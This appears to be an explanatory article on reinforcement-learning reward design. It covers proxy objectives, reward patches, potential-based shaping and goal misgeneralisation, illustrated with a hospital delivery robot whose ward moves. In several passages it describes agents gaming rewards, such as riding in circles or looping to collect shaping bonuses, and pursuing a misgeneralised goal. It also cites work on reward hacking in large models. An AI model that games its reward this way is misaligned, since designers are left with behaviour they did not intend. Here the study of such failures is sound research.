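# Whether training on a modified objective yields policies that generalise to changed environments

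## What does it mean to train on a modified objective and to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a numerical reward. A designer writes the reward function or trains a second model to supply one, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour until the reward is high. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

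The true utility is the reward function that expresses what the user or designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. A modified objective is any training reward that differs from it, by design or by mistake. Designers rarely train on the true utility itself. It may be hard to measure or too delayed for an agent to learn much from, or they may have added a term to the reward to prevent misbehaviour they saw in an earlier agent.

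People then use the policy in a different environment from the one they trained it in. For their purposes, it generalises if it still earns a high true utility there. If it doesn't, the modified objective may favour the wrong behaviour in the new environment, or the policy may pursue something else even though the objective is sound there.

### Policies, returns and regret

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and the dynamics $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call an MDP without its reward a world model. Separating the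 reward from the world model lets us ask what happens when a designer keeps the same reward but the world changes.

A policy is written $\pi(a\mid s)$. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: at $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. Averaged over chance, the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$ under reward $R$ is

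$$V^{R}(\pi;E)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Regret is the shortfall against the best policy available. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it for each environment separately:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{R}(\pi;E)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';E)-V^{R}(\pi;E).$$

The superscript matters because a policy can have zero regret under the reward it was trained on and high regret under the true utility. "Regret" without a label means regret under the true utility.

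Suppose a robot delivers medicine in a hospital, earning 10 for a delivery and losing 1 per step. The hospital does not want robots driving through a ward, so the true utility subtracts another 6 when that happens, but the designer left this penalty out of the training reward. At the entrance the robot can turn left, which takes 3 steps and crosses the ward, or right, which takes 5 steps and avoids it. Without discounting, the left route earns 7 in training but has a true return of 1. The right route has a training return and a true return of 5. A robot that maximises the training reward turns left, so its regret is 5 − 1 = 4.

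### Ways of modifying an objective

The robot's reward is a proxy, a modified objective used in place of the true utility because it is easier to specify or measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right terms but the wrong weights, such as a ward penalty of 1 where the hospital means 6. A proxy with an ontological error uses the wrong quantities to capture a concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time in their traffic simulation. A proxy with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes the congestion into side streets. They class an epidemic-control reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error, and the missing ward term would presumably be one too. They test a proxy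 by training a policy on it and scoring the result on the true reward, which is possible only if the experimenter has written down both rewards.

A designer can have good reason to use a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier work on reward design, which observed that an agent with limited abilities may do better by the designer's own standard when it optimises something else. This is one reason to add a bonus or penalty, which raises or lowers the reward for some actions or states so that the agent learns faster or behaves in a preferred way. Some of these terms are harmless in every environment, notably potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

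A patch is a term that removes an observed failure or favours a chosen action. Suppose hospital staff see the robot crossing the ward, and the designer adds a bonus of 4 for turning right at the entrance. In training, the right route now earns 9 and the left route earns 7. The robot therefore turns right, its true return is 5, and its regret falls to zero.

Finally, the reward may be learned. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of large language models build the training reward from human annotations, labels supplied by other AI models, or programs that verify answers. The survey defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true reward, a definition that fits every kind of modification. It also defines a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy reward. The robot example shows why the ordering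 is a better guide to behaviour than the gap. The unpatched proxy has a gap of −6 on the left route and 0 on the right. The patch changes the gap on the right to −4 and leaves the left unchanged, which moves the proxy further from the true reward but puts the two routes in the correct order.

That order is correct in one building.

### Ways an environment changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of interaction into five parts that can each change separately: the starting state, how the agent observes the state, how its policy runs in practice (for example, on less precise hardware), the dynamics, and the reward.

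When the start state changes, the robot begins at the back door, in corridors it rarely or never visited during training. The building and the reward stay the same.

The environment's dynamics can change. After the hospital polishes its floors, a left turn sometimes ends in a skid to the right, so the same action in the same state no longer leads to the same places with the same probabilities.

Researchers often train on a collection of environments and call each fully specified one a level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, which is to train on 200 fixed levels of a game and then test on the full range. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the move from training to use as a change in the probability of each level. For example,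 a layout found in one building in a thousand during training may be the usual one afterwards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that encounters lava, a terrain absent from its training. Its engineer wanted it to reach a target while keeping off the grass, and designed its reward around grass and dirt. The robot's terrain classifier has no category for lava, so it returns a meaningless label. The reward function computes an arbitrary value from that label, and the robot may drive straight in. Training could not have exposed the missing penalty, because a reward that penalised lava would have produced identical behaviour in every environment the engineer considered.

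Success under one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. In gridworld experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component they altered, and no method was best throughout. Varying a layout is much easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and published benchmarks vary the states more often than the dynamics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the states, 19 vary the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone.

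*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) bounds how much a measure of the policy's shortfall from the best actions can differ between training and use. The bound has separate terms for shifts in start states, dynamics and reward. For episodes of $H$ steps, the coefficient on the start-state shift grows in proportion to $H$ and the coefficient on the dynamics shift in proportion to $H^2$. A reward discrepancy of at most $\varphi$ per step adds $H(H+1)\varphi$, which is $30\varphi$ for a five-step delivery. These limits are often loose. For example, raising the robot's reward for each delivery from 10 to 11 counts as a reward shift but changes none of its choices.

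### The ward moves

If the hospital moves the ward to the right-hand route and changes nothing else, the result is a new level in the sense defined above. The true utility function is unchanged and still subtracts 6 for crossing a ward, but it now ranks the routes in the opposite order.

| Building and route | Steps | True utility | Proxy | Proxy with bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, left (ward) | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
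| Training, right | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| New, left | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| New, right (ward) | 5 | −1 | 5 | 9 |

The patched robot still turns right and gets a true return of −1 when it could have got 7. The unpatched proxy failed in the first building, but here it would have correctly sent the robot left.

A more careful choice of bonus would not have helped. With a bonus of $b$ the right route earns $5+b$ and the left route earns 7, so the robot turns right exactly when $b>2$. Neither expression mentions the ward, so the condition is the same in both buildings. Every bonus above 2 therefore repairs the training building and breaks the new one, every bonus below 2 does the reverse, and at exactly 2 the robot is indifferent. (Discounting at 0.9 moves the threshold to about 2.9 and alters nothing else.)

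Another possible patch is a penalty of $p$ for entering the ward. In the training building the left route then returns $7-p$ and the right route 5, so any $p$ above 2 sends the robot right. In the new building the left route returns 7 and the right route $5-p$, so any positive $p$ will do. Even a penalty of 3, half the true figure, works in both buildings. It fails if the ward is back on the left and the detour takes 8 steps, because the true returns are then 1 for left and 2 for right, but a penalty of 3 makes them 4 and 2, so the robot goes left. Still, this patch fails much less readily than the bonus, because it penalises entering the ward, which is what the hospital cares about, while the bonus rewards a turn that happened to avoid the ward in training.

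Whether the bonus was a mistake depends on how many buildings have the ward on the right. If a share $q$ of them do, the patched robot averages $5-6q$ in true return and the unpatched one $1+6q$, so the patch gives a higher average when $q$ is below one third. A designer who expects few such buildings can reasonably keep it, provided the expectation is right.

Kirk and colleagues describe a common measure, the generalisation gap, which is performance in training minus performance in testing. The patched robot scores 9 on its training reward in both buildings, so the gap is zero. On the true utility it drops from 5 to −1, a gap of 6. Anyone who monitors only the training reward will conclude that the policy has generalised perfectly, which is correct for that reward but not for the true utility.

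### A wrong objective or a wrong policy

Suppose the designer removes the bonus and trains on the true utility, ward penalty included, but still only in the first building. The robot correctly learns to turn right there, but it could have learnt at least two policies, "turn right" and "take the shortest route that avoids the ward". Both earn 5 in that building, so further training there will not separate them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general situation, in which two settings of a network's parameters perform equally well on the training data but differently on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance. If it finds "turn right", the robot drives through the relocated ward and gets −1.

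From the corridor this looks exactly like the failure of the patched robot. To separate the causes, write $\tilde R$ for the training reward, $\tilde\pi$ for the policy that is best under $\tilde R$ in the new environment $E'$, and $\pi^{*}$ for the policy that is best there under the true utility $R$. The regret of the trained policy $\pi$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{R}(\pi;E')=\underbrace{V^{R}(\pi^{*};E')-V^{R}(\tilde\pi;E')}_{\text{objective error}}+\underbrace{V^{R}(\tilde\pi;E')-V^{R}(\pi;E')}_{\text{policy error}}$$

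For the patched robot, the objective error is 7 − (−1) = 8 and the policy error is 0, because its behaviour maximises its reward. For the robot with the ward penalty, the objective error is 0 and the policy error is 8. The two errors can also cancel. If the patched robot had happened to learn "avoid the ward", which also earns the full 9 in the first building, it would turn left in the new one and do well, even though turning left doesn't maximise its reward there.

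*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralisation", taken from Shah and colleagues, for acting competently in a new environment towards a goal other than the one rewarded in training. In the paper's best-known case, a game-playing agent learnt to run to the right because the coin it was rewarded for always lay at that end. A robot that has memorised a sequence of wheel movements and jams against a wall when the corridor changes shows a failure of capability instead, because it no longer acts competently. The paper also gives a practical test for telling goal misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward, which is to score the bad behaviour on the training reward. The score is high if the reward was misspecified and low if the goal misgeneralised.

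Judging whether a policy scores highly or poorly requires a standard of comparison, and outside toy problems nobody knows the best policy. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead trains new policies directly in the test environment and measures how much better they do. If each robot keeps its own training reward, retraining in the new building doesn't improve the patched robot's score but raises the other's from −1 to 7. If the learning algorithm does badly in the new building, this comparison will hide the gap between the original policy and the best one.

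The right fix depends on whether the fault is in the policy or the objective. Training in both buildings fixes the policy error, because "turn right" no longer earns full reward under the ward penalty. It doesn't help the patched robot, whose reward favours turning right in both buildings. Replacing the bonus with a ward penalty corrects the objective, but the robot may keep turning right if it still trains only in the first building. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who work on the choice of training environments, assume that the reward signal is reliable in "distinguishing levels", where pursuing the proxy goal gives poor results under the true goal. They acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in exactly these corner cases.

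Recent surveys of AI risk make much the same distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misspecification, where the goal given to a system is an imperfect proxy, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can suffer from both. However, papers use the terms differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified objective, meaning that several goals fit the training data equally well, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls underspecification a frequent cause of misspecification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as parts of the specification along with the reward, so by that definition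 a designer who trains an agent in a single building has misspecified the task even if the reward function is perfect.

Separating objective error from policy error avoids most of this, but it works only if the training reward has a definite value in the new environment. A formula such as "minus 6 for entering a ward" has one. With a learned reward, the type of error depends on what one takes the objective to be. If the objective is the reward model's output, then a reward model that saw only the first building and learnt to score right turns highly is a wrong objective in the second. If the objective is the raters' judgement, then the objective was right, and the reward model made the same error as the robot that learnt only to turn right.

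## Which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged everywhere?

Designers often add a term to a reward only to speed up learning, but the term sometimes changes what the agent ends up doing. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions where each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step forward gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can repeat them forever and collect more than the reward for reaching the goal.

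The cure is to charge 3 for every step back. Going back and forth then loses 2, as it did before anyone added the bonus. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this into a general rule. Let a potential $\Phi$ assign a number to each state, and add to the base reward $R$ the term

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping adds a term $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the base reward $R$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The best policies under $R+F$ are exactly the best policies under $R$, whatever the base reward and the dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added term preserves the best policies for every base reward and all dynamics.

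### Why shaping is safe

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Take any episode that visits states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$ and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each state between the first and last adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, and the policy doesn't control that.

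The argument makes no use of the dynamics, which is why the result holds in every environment. It also covers more than the best policies. Since shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, it preserves their whole order, and the regret of any policy $\pi$ in any environment $E$ is the same with and without it:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{R+F}(\pi;E)=\mathrm{Reg}^{R}(\pi;E).$$

A nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the original, by the same margin.

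### Why nothing else is safe everywhere

Proving the converse requires an environment in which adding a given term changes which policies are optimal. Suppose first that $F$ gives a larger reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by one action than by another. If both actions lead to $s'$ with certainty and the base reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal until $F$ is added, which makes policies that use the lower-reward action suboptimal. A safe term can therefore depend only on $s$ and $s'$.

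Now suppose that two routes from the same state collect different discounted totals of $F$. If the dynamics let the agent take either route, and the base reward is again zero, $F$ makes one route better than the other. So under a safe term, all routes from a state $s$ must collect the same total, which we can write as $-\Phi(s)$. Splitting off the first step gives $-\Phi(s)=F(s,s')-\gamma\Phi(s')$, which rearranges into the shaping formula.

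When the base reward is zero, $F$ only breaks ties, but with other base rewards it can reverse a strict preference. If $F$ adds $\delta$ more reward on one route than on another, this happens when the base reward is $\delta/2$ higher on the second route.

More additions are safe if the guarantee doesn't have to hold for every base reward and every set of dynamics. If the designer cares about only one base reward, adding a second copy of it doubles all returns and leaves the best policy unchanged, although this is not usually potential shaping. If the dynamics are fixed, other changes also become safe, such as S'-redistribution, which alters the rewards for different next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, worked out the full set of safe changes for each task.

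Knowing part of the dynamics doesn't necessarily make additions other than shaping safe. The original proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues showed that shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer knows, say, that the agent moves on a grid but not where the walls are. Their proof requires that whenever two next states are possible from a state, different actions could lead to them. A designer who knows only that a robot will work in some building with corridors therefore still can't safely add anything except shaping.

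### Discounts and endings

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out that the cancellation works only if the $\gamma$ in the shaping term is the discount that the agent uses in learning. Practitioners sometimes leave the discount out, according to Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024). The shaping term is then too large by $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at each step. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent waiting in a state with potential 50 should receive a shaping reward of $-5$ per step but receives 0, so waiting there looks better than it should.

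Without discounting, the theorem requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that yields no further reward. With infinitely many states, the potential must be bounded, because otherwise it can grow as fast as the discount shrinks it, and the leftover term never disappears.

The condition on the end of an episode is the easiest to break. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has reward 0 and potential 1000, the second has reward 100 and potential 10, and the agent starts next to both in a state with potential 0. With shaping, the return is $1000\gamma$ for the first goal and $100+10\gamma$ for the second, so for any discount factor $\gamma$ above 10/99 the agent prefers the first goal, even though its original reward is 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the shaped returns are 900 and 109.

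The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last step subtracts the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's shaping reward to zero, but that only moves the problem one step back, to differences in potential between the states just before the goals. The zero-potential rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode, in which case any state can be the last.

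### Shaping the delivery robot

Suppose the hospital's designer tries to encourage the right turn with a potential of 4 on every corridor of the right-hand route and 0 everywhere else, including the delivery point. Without discounting, the robot gains 4 when it turns right and loses 4 when it delivers the medicine. The totals are therefore the same as under the original proxy, 5 for the right route and 7 for the left, and the robot still drives through the ward. Raising the potential of the entrance to 2 would lower both totals by 2. No choice of potential can change which route earns more, in this building or any other.

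When the base reward correctly includes the full ward penalty, shaping leaves the best route in each building unchanged, because the shaping term adds the same total to both routes. Shaping therefore neither introduces objective error nor removes error already in the base reward.

The bonus of 4 for turning right, by contrast, raises the total for one route and not the other, although both run from the entrance to the delivery point. No potential can do that. No potential can produce the 6-point ward penalty either, yet that penalty turns the proxy into the true utility and is right in every building. So an addition can fall outside the guarantee without being a mistake. A designer whose reward is wrong needs a term that changes which action is best, whether they write it by hand or learn it from data, and they cannot use the theorem to choose that term.

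### Advice about actions

People who want to help an agent learn often know something about actions ("turn right here") and have no numbers for the states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

$$F(s,a,s',a')=\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a).$$

The sum still telescopes, but it leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which the agent can change through its first action. The shaping therefore distorts the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. Even when these estimates are accurate for the shaped reward, they are lower than the original Q-values by $\Phi(s,a)$, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it chooses an action.

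Suppose the robot in the first building is trained on the true utility, where turning right is worth 5 and turning left is worth 1, and an adviser puts a potential of 5 on turning right at the entrance. After training, the shaped Q-values are 0 for right and 1 for left. A robot that takes the higher one goes left through the ward, against both its reward and the advice. Adding the potential back restores the values to 5 and 1, so the robot turns right. The advice affects learning early on, when all the Q-values are still zero and the added 5 makes the robot try the right turn first.

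Advice is awkward to write as a potential, though. If an expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two successive states, the two cancel and the agent receives nothing for following the advice. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to solve this problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, lets the expert supply any reward function. The agent learns a second set of values from the negative of that reward and uses the changing estimates as its potential. Earlier work had shown that state potentials can change over time without changing the best policy. They argued that in their method only the initial potential would bias the Q-values, so no correction would be needed if it started at zero.

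The new method looked encouraging in experiments on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where an expert advised agents by rewarding every move right or down. When agents received this reward directly, they learnt to move in circles to collect it, and got worse as training went on. Agents that received it through the new method reached the goal sooner than agents with no advice. The advice was good, so the experiments did not show what would happen with bad advice.

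Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. The derivation holds only for the first state and action the agent meets. At a later time $t$, the sum leaves a term $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, where $\Phi_t$ is the potential at that time and is no longer zero. Another result from Harutyunyan and colleagues gives a simpler reason to doubt the proof. They proved that once the potential has settled, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. An agent that makes no correction is then maximising the base reward plus the expert's reward, which is the naive addition they wanted to avoid.

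Behboudian and colleagues tested dynamic potential-based advice on a 2 × 2 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, every other move gave 0, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. The expert's advice was worth 1 for each move away from the goal, and the discount factor was 0.3. Averaged over 50 runs, agents without advice learnt the best policy, but agents with it did not. Raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference. An agent beside the goal that stepped away and back for ever would collect $1+0.3^2+0.3^4+\dots\approx1.10$ in advice, slightly more than the 1 it would get for reaching the goal, which may explain the failure.

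Adding the current potential back to the Q-values let agents find the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learnt more slowly than agents with no advice. The potential grows more negative as good advice accumulates, so the correction subtracts more from the advised action's Q-value than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

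Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the base reward and separate values from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)-\xi\,\Phi(s,a).$$

Here $\Phi$ again comes from the negated advice, so subtracting it favours what the expert recommends. The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero, leaving only the base reward. Agents using this method found the best policy despite bad advice. With good advice, they learnt faster than unadvised agents on the small grid, on the 20 × 20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose $C$ to suit the advice, using $C=5$ for the bad expert on the small grid and $C=50$ for the good one, which isn't possible without knowing how good the advice is. A poor choice of $C$ should only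 delay finding the best policy, provided the agent keeps exploring and learning after the advice has gone.

Forbes and Wang (2025) propose a method for adding bonuses that reward agents for exploring. Potential-based versions of such bonuses must add up to the same discounted total whatever the agent does. Their method, Action-Dependent Optimality Preserving Shaping, lets the total depend on the agent's actions and still provably preserves the set of best policies. They used it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose rewards are so rare that agents struggle to learn without exploration bonuses. This is consistent with the result from Ng and colleagues. A fixed term that isn't potential shaping must change the best policies for some base reward and dynamics, so the method can succeed only by fitting the bonus to the task at hand. A bonus fitted to one environment is therefore not guaranteed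 to preserve the best policies in another.

### Learners that never reach the best policy

All these guarantees concern the best policy, and a real agent may stop learning before it finds one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows what shaping does during learning for Q-learning agents. Such an agent keeps a table of Q-values and after each step moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose one agent receives a shaping reward based on $\Phi$, while another receives no shaping but starts with the first agent's Q-values plus $\Phi(s)$ for every action in each state $s$. If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amount at every step, because $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ enters the first agent's update through the reward and the second's through its Q-values. The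 tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the Q-values in a state, so under those rules the two agents also behave identically.

Shaping is therefore a choice of starting point, and a bad one can slow learning. Suppose the robot trains on the true utility in the first building, with its Q-table initialised to zero and no discounting. It always takes the action with the higher Q-value, and each update replaces the old entry completely. Without shaping, it settles on the right-hand route after five trips along it, because the delivery reward takes that many trips to propagate back through the table to the entrance.

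If the right-hand corridors have a potential of −20, the entry for turning right falls to −21 the first time the robot turns that way. The robot gets the 20 back on delivery, but this changes only the entry for the last corridor. The entry for turning left never falls below −8 and soon settles at 1, so the robot never turns right again. Turning right is still the best policy under this reward, so the robot's regret of 4 is all policy error. With enough training, occasional random turns would correct the table.

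Wiewiora points out that an agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high reduce this to polynomial time. Parr tells students that a terrible potential does limited damage because the optimal policy doesn't change, but this is reassuring only if training lasts long enough.

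Even with a perfect potential, learning speed can depend on the initial Q-values, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found on a 25 × 25 grid. If $\Phi$ is the best achievable return from each state, every optimal action has a shaped value of exactly 0 and every other action a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But if the Q-values start at zero, an action the agent has never tried looks as good as an optimal one. Starting slightly below zero works better, because the first optimal action the agent tries then immediately looks better than the others.

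Wiewiora's equivalence holds exactly when the agent stores its value estimates in a table. Large agents use neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and their training often reuses stored experience or rescales the rewards. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods whose guidance changes during training and asks when the guarantees still hold under these conditions. It is not yet known how quickly the guidance can change without destabilising the learner.

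An agent that reaches the optimum in training may still have learnt "turn right" instead of "avoid the ward". Shaping keeps both policies optimal in the first building and does not determine which one the agent learns. A potential changes the agent's early estimates, and therefore the experience it gathers, so it could make either policy more likely to be learnt, and nobody would see the difference until the ward moved.

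## Does a reward that works in one environment work when the dynamics change?

Potential shaping still preserves the optimal policy when the dynamics change, because the proof holds for any dynamics. Most rewards that produce the right behaviour in training have no such guarantee, and may work only because of where each action led in that environment. We can test whether a reward carries over by retraining the agent on it in the new environment. If the agent finds the best policy for that reward, any remaining regret is objective error.

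### Many rewards, one best policy

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards share their best policies in a given environment. Take a reward $R_1$ and let $\Psi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. A second reward $R_2$ has the same best policies if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under $R_1$. They call the change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ an optimality-preserving transformation, and proved that two rewards share all their best policies only if such a transformation connects them. $\Psi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under the new reward. The best actions must reach it and all others must fall short, by any amount.

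In the delivery robot's first building, turning right at the entrance is better than turning left under both the true utility and the proxy with a bonus of 4. Under this proxy, $\Psi$ is 9 at the entrance. The right turn reaches that value, and the left turn falls 2 short. Under the true utility, the right turn is better by 4.

The inequality contains the dynamics $T$, so it may fail when they change. Moving the ward changes the dynamics if we describe states by what they are, because turning right used to lead to an ordinary corridor and now leads to a ward. The patched proxy then still favours the right turn, although the left turn is better under the true utility.

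The same ambiguity limits inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. If every demonstration shows the expert turning right in the first building, the algorithm cannot distinguish between these two rewards, however many demonstrations it has.

### Moving reward between next states

One kind of optimality-preserving transformation is especially fragile. $R_2$ is an S'-redistribution of $R_1$ under dynamics $T$ if every action in every state has the same expected reward:

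$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')]=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,S')].$$

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance, and each outcome is truly worth 1. A modified reward of 11 for reaching A and −9 for reaching B also averages 1, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. If the chance of reaching A changes to $p$, the true value is still 1, but the expected modified reward becomes $11p-9(1-p)=20p-9$, which is 9 when $p$ is 0.9 and −7 when $p$ is 0.1.

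Skalse and colleagues proved (Theorem 4.2) that the distortion can take any value. Let $T_1$ be the training dynamics, $T_2$ the new dynamics, and $L(s,a)$ any real-valued function of states and actions. Then some S'-redistribution of the true reward under $T_1$ has expected value $L(s,a)$ under $T_2$ for every state-action pair where the two dynamics differ.

The proof treats each state and action separately. Write the probabilities of the next states as a vector $p$ in training and $q$ in the new environment, and write the true rewards as $r_1$ and the rewards we are looking for as $r$. They must satisfy

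$$p\cdot r=p\cdot r_1,\qquad q\cdot r=L(s,a).$$

Both $p$ and $q$ sum to one, so if they differ, neither is a multiple of the other and the two equations have a solution. In the example, the rewards $1+d$ and $1-d$ satisfy the first equation for every $d$, and the second gives $d=(L-1)/(2q_A-1)$, where $q_A$ is the new chance of reaching A. With $q_A=0.9$ and $L=9$, $d$ is 10, so the rewards are 11 and −9.

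The theorem establishes that the training data cannot exclude a disastrous reward, but not how often a learning algorithm would choose one. If the chance of reaching A moves only from 0.5 to 0.51, an expected reward of 9 requires rewards of 401 and −399. The original 11 and −9 would give 1.2, which is only slightly wrong. A slight change in dynamics therefore does great harm only if the reward was already extreme, and an algorithm that prefers simple or moderate rewards would probably settle on 1 and 1 instead. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss how such preferences could reduce the problem. For example, if the true reward is likely to be sparse and the algorithm looks for a sparse reward, then only the ambiguity among sparse rewards matters.

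Transitions that never happen in training are a worse problem. Their probability is zero, so their rewards drop out of the expectation, and an S'-redistribution can set those rewards to anything. If the new building has a door where the old one had a wall, the reward for going through the door depends entirely on how the algorithm assigns rewards to transitions it hasn't seen.

Asking people to compare outcomes solves part of this problem. Skalse and colleagues considered raters who choose between short pieces of behaviour, including single steps. These raters make more mistakes when the two returns are close, and a known formula gives the error rate. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every transition that is possible in training. A rater comparing the step to A with the step to B would find them equally good, which rules out 11 and −9. But the result holds only if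 raters' mistakes follow that formula exactly, and it doesn't determine the reward for using the new door. If raters see only whole episodes, some potential shaping also remains undetermined.

### New dynamics, discounts and starting states

Algorithms that learn from an expert's actions rather than from comparisons must make an assumption about how the expert chooses. Skalse and Abate studied the usual assumptions: that the expert always takes a best action, that it takes better actions with exponentially higher probability, or that it maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. They found that under any of these assumptions, it is impossible to guarantee that the best policies for the learnt reward will be the right ones when the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

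They presumed at the time that a small change would do little harm. The following year, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this isn't guaranteed either. They used a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and at most 1. However slight the change in dynamics, the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour include some that are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. (The distance ignores the overall size of the rewards, so 401 and −399 count as much as any others.)

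Their example is an agent on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, and its other moves slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both. Once the floor is dry, every step is straight, so the agent goes left under the second reward.

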